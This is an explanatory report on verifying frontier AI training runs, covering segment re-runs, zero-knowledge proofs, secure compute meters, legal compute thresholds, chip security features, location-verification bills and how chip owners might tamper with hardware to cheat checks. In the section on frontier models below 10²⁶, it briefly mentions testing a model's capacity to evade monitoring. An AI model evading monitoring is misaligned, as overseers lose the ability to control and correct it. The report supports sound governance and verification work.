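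Repeating a whole training run exactly is harder, because one unpredictable component is enough to change the result. The mathematical libraries, the compiler, the data pipeline and the communication between chips must all behave identically, and an update to any of them can introduce a difference. If the Verifier re-runs a segment on 300 chips instead of the original 10,000, its software must still add the results in the original order. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could either use hardware identical to the Prover's or imitate that hardware's arithmetic in software. With the second option, the Verifier would not need to buy the same chips, but nobody has extended the imitation from individual circuits to a complete model.

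### Proofs that need no re-run

A zero-knowledge proof would let the Prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights. The Verifier would check a short mathematical proof instead of repeating the training, and would not need to set a tolerance or trust any chip. If the Prover had committed to its data and seed in advance, the proof could show that training with them produces the weights in the snapshot.

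The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. Srivastava and colleagues compared their own method with two zero-knowledge systems:

| Task | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-run with a rounding log |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 262,144 items with logistic regression, a simple statistical model (Garg and colleagues, 2023) | At least 72 seconds and 350 MB | 7 seconds and 106 KB |
| One training step on 16 images with a network of 10 million parameters (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) | 22 minutes and 1.36 MB | 6 seconds and 1.2 MB |

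At 22 minutes per step, proving a run of 25,000 steps would take more than a year, even though the network has only a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as a trillion-parameter model. The size of the proof is much less of a problem.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, June 2026) proposes re-running as the main plan, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan for when they mature. That order seems right, because a thousandfold improvement would cut the 22 minutes to 1.3 seconds, but only for a network that is tiny by current standards.

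### Checking a record without seeing it

Until such proofs are practical, someone has to run the tests on the real weights, data and code. Choi and colleagues assume that the Prover can show all of these to the Verifier and trust it to keep them secret. A company might trust its own government with them, but a state would be very unlikely to trust a rival.

Shavit's solution is to run the tests on a trusted cluster, cut off from the outside world. The check has four steps:

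1. The Prover gives the Verifier hashes of the transcript but keeps the transcript itself.
2. Later, the Prover loads the real data, settings and checkpoints into the trusted cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
3. The cluster re-runs segments and carries out the other tests.
4. The cluster reports only whether the transcript passed and whether the run followed the rules.

The cluster can also test the finished model's abilities, so the Verifier never needs its own copy of the weights. The Prover has to keep a transcript for every run that the Verifier's sample of chips might have recorded, including small experiments, because the Verifier cannot tell from a shard how large the run was.

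In the running example, 10,000 chips take about 29 days to complete 10²⁵ FLOP. A trusted cluster of 300 similar chips could re-run 3% of that work in another 29 days. The cluster must also have enough memory to hold the model. A trillion parameters, plus the two extra numbers Adam stores for each, take up 6 terabytes at two bytes per number. Storing them would fill the memory of 75 H100s, leaving no room for the other data used in training.

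Shavit warns that keeping the trusted cluster compatible with the Prover's machines may be difficult, and some developers use chips that a Verifier can't buy. Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover re-run a chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints at much shorter intervals. The Verifier then picks one of the shorter segments and, if necessary, asks the Prover to divide it again, until the piece is small enough to check. This would save computing power, but the Verifier would still need somewhere confidential to check the last piece.

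It is also unclear where two rival states would find chips that both trust. One answer is to put the tests inside a TEE. Ansari considers TEEs better suited to small, well-defined checks than to whole frontier runs, and re-running a single segment is much closer to such a check. *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026) describes an audit design that uses a TEE to keep each side's data secret from the other. In this design, every participant checks the attestation report with its own nonce before releasing any data, so nobody has to rely on another participant or on a central checking service. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a May 2026 report by Tlaie Boria for Pour Demain, a Brussels organisation, on facilities in which the Prover replays the calculations that the Verifier has challenged. These facilities attest the replay and control what information leaves.

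These designs still depend on the companies that make and certify the chips. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial vendor to resist its own government or foreign ones, and proposes a facility in which the two sides never have to trust the same digital component. Fast but untrusted machines would do the re-running. Much simpler devices would calculate hashes, compare results and control what leaves the room. Several of these devices, from different suppliers, would repeat the same work so that each side could rely on its own device. Guards and sensors would monitor for hidden transmissions. Confidential data would never leave the facility, even in encrypted form.

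Cankaya wants to build this design from existing components within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya published it as a draft to attract criticism. It relies on repeating calculations exactly, which is still difficult for training.

Even in a facility that both sides accept, the Verifier could not tell from a failed check alone whether the Prover had cheated. A cosmic ray could have flipped a bit, or the checking software could have mishandled an unusual case. If the Verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement, but a Prover that can dismiss every mismatch as a fault has little reason to fear the checks. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to measure the normal rate of faults beforehand and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but has not yet worked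 out what those should be.

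## Can a chip prove how many operations a run used?

Many rules on training depend on the total number of operations in a run. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues called for "high-precision compute measurement" because developers had no common way to count operations. Developers monitored their own machines and often published the compute used to train a new model, but anyone comparing two projects had to recalculate the figures from what the papers disclosed.

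Operation counts for training runs are hard to compare. Training programs mix number formats, and an 8-bit operation needs much less hardware than a 64-bit one, although each counts as one FLOP. A project may use several kinds of chip. It may also start from an existing model, and its count looks much smaller if the developer leaves out the compute that went into that model.

Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI lab account for the computing power used in a single project in as much detail as it could, then report whether others could do the same. They admitted that this would have costs and that nobody had clear measures of success. They also thought it could help with oversight, because an auditor who finds that a company has more computing power than it reported using on a project can ask what the rest was used for.

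### A meter that the owner cannot reset

AI chips already have performance counters that record many of their operations, including arithmetic, memory accesses and data sent to other chips, so that programmers can find what is slowing a program down. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, Aidan O'Gara and colleagues point out that the user can reset these counters. They propose secure meters that would count similar events but stay outside the user's control. The chip would sign each reading, as it signs an attestation report.

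The chip also has to keep its total when it loses power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so it cannot record every operation. If the chip saved its total to flash once an hour, a Prover could erase almost the whole count by cutting the power just before each save. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that stores enough energy for one last save when the power fails. Another option is to round the total up at every restart, so that cutting the power never lowers it.

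The meter would also need a large register, or it would have to count in units larger than one operation. A 64-bit counter that recorded every operation would overflow after about 13 hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the realistic H100 rate used earlier.

A TEE could read the meters and sign the results, which would show that the readings came from that chip and that the owner had not altered them. O'Gara and colleagues see this as one use of TEEs but doubt that a TEE is necessary for it. A secure meter and a small module that only signs and encrypts might be enough, and would avoid the extra encryption steps that can slow a TEE down. A separate processor next to the AI chip could also be used. The small module seems the better starting point if the Verifier wants only a count, because it is easier to examine than a TEE.

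Even a perfect meter records only how much arithmetic the chip did, not which run the arithmetic was for. A workload certificate could help by including the meter's readings at the start and end of a run, but if two programs share the chip, the software must also work out how many of the operations belong to each.

The Verifier then has to add up the readings from thousands of chips. If a Prover leaves 1,000 of its 10,000 chips out of the report, the total falls by a tenth, but every signature is still valid. O'Gara and colleagues note that one chip's report may be of little use to an auditor, and call for research on how TEEs across many GPUs could report on a model together. The Verifier would also need to know which chips were connected during the run. A Prover might still split the work between clusters that are supposed to be separate, or between several cloud companies, so that no single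 report shows the whole run.

### One run, counted three ways

Suppose a Prover trains a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 10,000 chips. Each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second in a 16-bit format, about the same as an H100.

If the Verifier has a verified transcript, it can calculate the total from the size of the model and the data. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and the gradients take about four more, which gives

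C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For this run, C is 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as comparing tokens with one another in long documents. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters used. If this model used an eighth of its parameters for each token, N would be 125 billion and the total would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵. A Verifier with the transcript would know which figure to use, but an outsider who knew only the model's full size could overestimate the total by a factor of eight.

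Secure meters might give a higher total for the same run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when computing the gradients. If the program recalculates all of them, it does about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The meters would then record 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a third more than the formula gives. Both totals are correct, but a limit of 10²⁶ falls between them, so a rule would have to specify whether repeated operations count.

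The Verifier can also estimate the total from the time that the chips spent on the run:

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that goes into useful work. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 22.5 million seconds, or 260 days, and the formula gives 10⁴ × 2.25 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9 × 10²⁵. The Verifier could confirm the number of chips and the length of the run by inspection, but it would have to estimate the utilisation or accept the Prover's figure.

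| Assumed utilisation | Estimated total | Compared with a limit of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| 35% | 7.9 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| 40% | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| 45% | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Above |
| 50% | 1.13 × 10²⁶ | Above |

Any percentage error in the utilisation produces the same percentage error in the total. Here, a difference of five percentage points in utilisation is enough to change whether the run appears to break the limit.

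The number format can cause a larger error. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so at the same utilisation an 8-bit version of this run would finish in 130 days. A Verifier who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would estimate 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the true total. The gap may be wider on newer chips. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), puts the ratio at 4.4 for NVIDIA's Rubin generation.

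Power meters can show when the chips were busy, which helps the Verifier check the Prover's claim that they were idle. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would use at most about 44 gigawatt-hours in 260 days, not counting cooling and other equipment. To estimate the number of operations from the energy used, the Verifier must know how much energy each operation takes. That depends on the chip, the number format and the program, and a chip waiting for data still draws power.

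Chip-time gives a firm upper limit on operations without any estimate of utilisation. At their peak 16-bit rate, 10,000 chips would need 116 days to do 10²⁶ operations, so a shorter 16-bit run on those chips must fall below that figure. If the Prover might have used 8-bit arithmetic, only runs shorter than 58 days are certain to fall below it. This limit could clear many small runs without opening any chip, but not the 260-day run, whose upper limit is 2.25 × 10²⁶ even at 16 bits.

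### Making the totals add up

Baker and colleagues combine transcripts, which each cover a single run, with chip-time, which covers everything a cluster did. They call this compute accounting. After testing the Prover's declarations, the Verifier checks that the declared work adds up to the total expected from the cluster. It could estimate that total with sensors such as power meters. A shortfall suggests that the Prover left something out.

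Baker and colleagues account for compute rather than data or algorithms because high-end AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings, so inspectors can track them without looking into much else. A dataset is harder to track because it takes up very little space, and many other projects may use something similar.

Suppose the Prover declares only the 260-day run, and the Verifier accepts that 40% is the best utilisation the cluster could reach. If a skilled team could reach 45%, the declared run would need only about 231 days. The Prover could use the other 29 days for an undeclared run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, and the declared run would still appear to account for all 260 days.

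The Prover therefore has a reason to understate how efficiently its software could run. The Verifier needs to work out for itself the best utilisation for a given workload and cluster, and how much power the cluster should use at that level. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. It is hard because utilisation depends on how the developer divides the model among chips, and developers keep finding better ways to divide it.

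Duplicated operations, one of the practical questions Baker and colleagues examine, complicate the accounts further. An honest Prover repeats work when it recalculates intermediate results, or when a chip fails and the run returns to its last checkpoint. A Verifier who did not allow for this would find operations that no declaration explained. A dishonest Prover could declare the same calculation many times, do it once and copy the answer, which would free the chips for other work. Re-running a sample of the declared calculations would not reveal this, since every copy is correct.

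A Prover could also overstate the compute it used on inference by answering users with a somewhat smaller model than it declared. Baker and colleagues consider letting people with small amounts of data vouch for it themselves, to protect their privacy, but warn that these users might not notice the smaller model.

### The legal thresholds

The revoked US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's 10²⁵, and state laws have since adopted the order's figure. California's definition, in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". New York also uses 10²⁶, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

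California's wording settles some of the questions from 2020. It includes integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by switching from floating-point numbers to integers. It does not distinguish between 8-bit and 64-bit operations. It also counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, so a developer cannot leave out the operations used to train the model it started from.

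But the definition gives no method of counting. It does not mention recalculated results, or the compute that another model uses to write training data. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to count, because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. Suppose the trillion-parameter model, after its 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of initial training, writes 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them. The training adds 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 9.9 × 10²⁵. Writing the attempts takes another 3 × 10²⁴, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶. The words "computing for" reinforcement learning seem to cover both the writing and the training, but a developer close to the threshold would have reason to argue otherwise.

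None of these laws requires evidence from the hardware. Ansari's April 2026 review of the EU, US and UK rules found only companies' own figures. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California relies on companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims about risks.

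This could change, because California has to review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered and whether a developer can tell before training begins. A developer can calculate 6 × N × D from its plans, but outsiders have nothing to check those plans against. They could check a meter's readings, but only after the chips have done the work. A law could use the formula to decide who has to report and meters to check the reports afterwards, with an agreed allowance for repeated work.

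Companies might also open their records voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. This would be close to the detailed accounting that Brundage and colleagues wanted, but the evaluators would depend on the company's own monitoring systems unless the chips had secure meters.

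### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some models that had advanced the frontier, and many had used "considerably less" (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. The figure is therefore close to the quantity California's law counts.

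Kaplan added that public estimates of these models' compute had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that one group of Claude models took 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimated number of chips by assuming 16-bit arithmetic, lower utilisation and less training data per parameter. There is a good case for meters because outsiders can only guess at all three.

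However, accurate meters would only confirm that these models are below the threshold. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer in California, because one model above 10²⁶ operations is enough, and Nesov thinks its largest models probably used more. Any duty that applies only to models above the threshold would not cover the rest, including some of the most capable in the world.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. When algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually allows more capable models. backslashN sees this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, since smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers expected. Nesov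 replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶ operations, which would take 10,000 chips 290 days instead of more than two years.

Governments could lower the threshold, but the rules would then cover a larger number of ordinary models and require more accurate accounts. In the example above, a five-point error in utilisation hid a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of that size may be tolerable if the aim is to catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not if a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a dangerous model.

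A total also doesn't show how well a developer used its operations. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's comparison of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Kaplan uses such cases to show how much reinforcement learning can add. California's count includes the operations used for reinforcement learning but weights them the same as any others.

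Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set common limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, alongside other measurements. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a separate question from whether anyone can verify it. A government could still use an operation count to decide which runs to examine, but the tests Anthropic proposes would need access to the finished model and to the developer's research records.

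## Which hardware features did the 2020–2023 proposals say were missing?

Workload certificates need a trusted execution environment (TEE), weight snapshots need firmware that can read the chip's memory, and a trustworthy operation count needs a meter that the owner can't reset. Researchers who proposed these checks between 2020 and 2023 acknowledged that AI chips lacked some of these features.

### From enclaves to a security module

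Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to have evidence for their claims about privacy and security, such as a guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip. TEEs, which they call secure enclaves, could help provide that evidence, but in 2020 enclaves existed only on general-purpose hardware. Researchers had demonstrated machine learning in enclaves on CPUs and GPUs, and had passed parts of a calculation from an enclave to less secure hardware, but had not done this on chips designed for machine learning, such as TPUs.

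Their example of the overhead is Myelin, a system that trains models inside a CPU's enclave. One pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes with Myelin and 12.3 minutes on an unprotected CPU, a slowdown of about 5%. The finished image-recognition network was 90.8% accurate, compared with 92.4% without protection. Having to use a CPU slowed training much more, since Graphcore's protected accelerator later trained more than ten times as fast as a protected CPU.

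Putting enclaves on AI chips would add another expense, because a chipmaker would have to invest in security again for each new design. If the work cost $50 million, for example, it would add $50 to the cost of each chip in a run of a million, but $5,000 in a run of 10,000. Many makers of AI chips were small companies. Brundage and colleagues also doubted that an enclave would suit every accelerator, because accelerators use chip space differently and may face different threats. They recommended that industry and academia either develop security features for AI chips or agree on the best way to use existing enclaves.

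NVIDIA has since put TEEs on its data-centre GPUs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs contain a separate security processor that starts from unchangeable memory as soon as the GPU has power. This processor checks the other firmware before letting it run. Both generations use the same simplified start-up process.

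Shavit's 2023 scheme requires more than an enclave. It assumes that a chip can verify and attest its firmware, block a return to an older version, and sign, authenticate and encrypt messages. These are standard functions of a hardware security module, a component that protects secret keys. To take weight snapshots, the firmware must also be able to interrupt the chip's work, read its memory and run code on its main processor. If the chip stores the hashes itself, it needs permanent memory that only this firmware can write to.

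Each chip also needs an identity that nobody can change. Inspectors would compare the serial number burned into a chip with a directory of owners, to confirm that they had the right chip and that the Prover had not secretly sold it. The chip's keys need protection from side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret from physical effects such as power use.

Pairing older chips with a host CPU could supply attestation. However, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the required features, and governments might be unable to modify or even find these chips. If each older chip does 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 of them can complete a run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 116 days. The scheme cannot rule out runs small enough to complete on such chips.

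In January 2024, CNAS proposed that every high-performance data-centre AI chip contain a hardened security module. The module would check the chip's firmware and software, and could also require an operating licence, a chip-specific key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If the owner refused a legally required check, the regulator could let the licence expire.

A valid licence shows only that someone has allowed the chip to operate, not what the chip did. CNAS relied on TEEs for evidence about a training run, such as the dataset or the amount of computation it used.

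CNAS found that AI chips already had some, but not all, of the components of this design. It thought chipmakers could probably add the rest with moderate effort by extending existing functions. The main difficulty would be making the hardware resist tampering or show signs of it, which CNAS estimated would take leading firms 18 months to 4 years.

### Which gaps remain in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". "Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

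| Feature | Training claim it serves | Who called it missing, or assumed it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on the AI chip | This program produced these weights from this data | Brundage and colleagues called it missing | On sale from NVIDIA, but not for a whole frontier cluster |
| Secure boot and firmware attestation | The chip loaded the approved recording firmware | Shavit assumed it | Present on the H100; Ansari rates attestation that can withstand a state as requiring R&D |
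| Rollback protection | The Prover did not switch to firmware that keeps no log | Shavit assumed it | A known technique, but chipmakers have yet to release logging firmware for it to protect |
| Interrupts, memory access and protected storage for snapshots | The chip held these weights at this moment | Shavit assumed them | Ansari rates proof of training as requiring R&D |
| Permanent identity and protected keys | This record came from this chip | Shavit assumed them | NVIDIA fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture; an owner may still try to extract them |
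| Secure operation meter | The run used no more than X FLOP | Brundage and colleagues asked for precise measurement, without specifying a meter on the chip | The H100 has counters, but Ansari rates secure metering as requiring R&D |
| Operating licence | None directly, but it can force the owner to accept checks | CNAS proposed it | Ansari rates licences enforced by hardware as requiring R&D |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | The chip's other evidence is genuine | CNAS called it the main technical challenge | Still under development |

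Ansari points out that adapting the H100's existing performance counters would be the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the least secure against someone determined to cheat.

Ansari chose to rate cautiously, using the less optimistic source where sources disagreed. The rating for TEEs relies partly on outdated information about multi-GPU protection, but even NVIDIA's newer systems do not provide a secure meter or take weight snapshots.

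### Security that customers were already buying

Shavit expected demand for ordinary security to drive the development of much of the hardware. As training became more expensive, developers would worry more about theft of their models. Cloud companies would want to prove to customers that their data had stayed on the chips. Governments could increase both kinds of demand through their own purchasing, for example through FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

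Similar features were already common outside AI. Many online games use a TPM to prevent cheating. In a follow-up, CNAS (2024) describes the Secure Enclave in iPhones and MacBooks as a highly reliable example that puts the customer's security and privacy first. The Secure Enclave also deters theft by allowing only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run.

Secure boot, protected keys, attestation and TEEs help an owner keep other people out. A snapshot logger or a secure meter collects evidence about the owner for someone else, so customers have little reason to pay for one. Protecting the customer can also make verification harder. For example, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode switches off the performance counters.

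Operating licences were only partly missing. Ansari cites a proposal in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, and compares it to Intel On Demand, which sold customers access to features already built into their processors. Chipmakers therefore know how to make a function depend on a key. A regulator's licence would be harder to build because the chip's owner would have a strong reason to defeat it. It would also be harder to agree on, because other countries might not accept an American company or agency deciding whether their chips work.

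Tamper protection could have commercial buyers, such as AI developers that fear theft from their data centres. But *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, argues that chipmakers would have invested more if this demand were strong. It gives the example of FlexHEG, a design in which a secure processor monitors everything that enters or leaves an AI chip. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million and demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, but the post reports that none are currently active.

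IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes public funding for the missing work, through a specialised research organisation or a programme modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency. Public funding makes sense especially for meters and loggers, since a government would be their main customer. Chipmakers would still have to cooperate, because an outside laboratory cannot add a circuit to NVIDIA's next GPU.

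### Open designs for the root of trust

A Verifier must also trust the component that signs the reports. Besides Google's OpenTitan, Shavit named a second open root of trust, Caliptra. It comes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. By March 2023, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to integrate Caliptra into their chips.

The security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra's public code in October of that year and could consult the hardware design when it needed to understand the underlying circuits. A treaty inspectorate could do the same without asking a chipmaker for access, and could repeat the review after each update.

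OpenTitan and Caliptra still appear in newer proposals. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommend either one for their secure processor, so that the public can examine the part that checks the rules. According to the Linux documentation, however, the root of trust in Hopper and Blackwell is NVIDIA's own Foundation Security Processor. The H100 went on sale before the companies' agreement on Caliptra became public, so the agreement could affect only later chips.

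For *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, Census Labs tested what outsiders can check on an H100 by renting early versions of protected Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs and H100 GPUs and examining their reports, keys and measurements. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but the researchers could not independently verify the firmware at the base of the chain of trust, and the signing process concentrated trust in the vendors. A cloud customer already trusts NVIDIA and Intel and so may accept this, but a government checking a rival's training runs would have more reason to object.

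Even a fully open root of trust would cover only a small part of the chip. The Verifier would still have to confirm that the factory built the published design, and someone would still have to write the firmware that takes snapshots or counts operations.

### How long the remaining work would take

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) was optimistic about what inspectors could verify at the time or in the near future. Its list included the amount of computing power, its division between training and inference, the location of chips, and the origin of training data. CNAS also thought some features could arrive quickly, since chipmakers could use firmware updates to install early versions of an operating licence on exported chips.

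The optimistic view is strongest when a regulator is dealing with a company that broadly cooperates. The regulator can inspect the company's offices, question its staff and fine it for false statements, so the chip's evidence doesn't have to withstand every attack. Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for this purpose and reserving stronger hardware for international agreements.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) shows why firmware may not be enough for a treaty. The researchers behind it had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch as the fastest option, but warned that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat it at a single point. They now propose building thousands of small security blocks into each future chip, each of which would check separately for permission to operate. Ansari reports that a chip could have 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, or 400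 million transistors in total, which is only 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. But chipmakers would have to include the blocks in a new design, and customers would have to buy the new chips.

CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari adds four years for widespread deployment, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If chipmakers had begun in January 2024, they would finish between mid-2029 and early 2032. If they began in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034.

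Even this may be too short for chips that must withstand attacks by a state. The forum post on hardware cites CNAS's full report as estimating that fully tamper-proof hardware would take 4 to 8 years to develop, so the 18-month figure probably refers to a weaker standard. The post subtracts a year for progress since 2024, adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres, and arrives at 2032 to 2037. It estimates 2029 to 2033 for tamper-evident parts added to existing chips. Its author is unsure about these estimates and notes that AI could speed up development. AI would probably help less with deployment, which depends on factories and on customers replacing expensive machines.

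Rapid growth in the number of chips reduces old chips' share of computing power, but not what they can do. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the required features from now on, old chips would provide only about 6% of the total after four years. But 10,000 of them could still complete the same 116-day run, and better algorithms might by then produce a more capable model from it. Shavit therefore recommended adding the features before governments had agreed on rules that would use them. Early versions would also give engineers time to find and fix flaws.

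The sceptical view seems right for treaties, and the optimistic one for a domestic regulator that needs only modest assurance. How far the two views differ also depends on the claim being verified. Existing hardware can already sign a statement about which code it loaded, but a firmware update cannot add a protected counter or a sealed enclosure to a chip built without one.

### Bills that ask where chips are

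US lawmakers have moved towards requiring security features on AI chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

A chip can provide evidence of its location by answering a message from a server whose position is known. The server sends a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on the distance:

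distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. The owner can delay the response to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

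The method uses a secret key and a nonce, as remote attestation does, and a Verifier could reuse both for a training record. By itself, however, the answer contains no information about the chip's work, so an idle chip would pass the same test as one partway through a 10²⁶-FLOP training run.

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US Congress. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. As a possible first step towards checking what the chips do, the department would also have to study additional features within a year, including "workload verification methods", and could then require any it found appropriate.

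The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the bill for "implementing location verification".

In June 2026, Huizenga offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would require features that help establish whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and its list of methods to study no longer names workload verification. The department could still study workload verification under a general heading for ways to prevent unauthorised use.

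The amendment would also do little to produce the hardware that verification needs. It does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location checks, or features such as kill switches that could limit what a chip does. An exporter might not need to change the chip at all, because the amendment also counts inspections of the buyer's site and "periodic attestations" as security mechanisms. These attestations are statements by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, rather than reports signed by a chip.

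In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March version calls for periodic rather than random inspections, which could give owners time to move evidence. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also finds the deadlines too long. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement, and the later texts allow a year.

The industry has disagreed about whether even location checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did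 not respond to requests for comment. The forum post on hardware reports that NVIDIA already seems to offer optional location verification. NVIDIA's confidential computing provides evidence about code, but customers choose whether to use it.

By July 2026, the Senate's defence bill was also likely to include the Chip Security Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. The final text of the defence bill was still under negotiation. Huizenga's amendment would not apply to chips inside the United States, so developers training models there would not have to add security features or report on their runs.

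## What if the chip's owner tampers with it?

Companies mostly buy attestation and TEEs to protect confidential work on somebody else's machine. When a government checks a training run, the suspect is the chip's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory and work on it for months. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the H100's security features suit customers who share a cloud but do not protect the GPU from physical attack. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, and Intel responded that its protections do not cover such attacks. A Prover that had a chip's key could sign a log of invented hashes.

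### How far the owner will go

CNAS considers three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. It counts anyone who tries to get around a chip's controls as an adversary, including an otherwise friendly company that wants to avoid a regulation.

- In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little reason to attack the hardware. A company that reports to its own government is often in this position, because a false report could lead to fines or prosecution.
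- In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner will cheat if it expects to get away with it, as Shavit assumes of the Prover.
- In an openly adversarial setting, the owner does not mind if others find out. A smuggler has no inspections to worry about, and neither does a state that has left a treaty.

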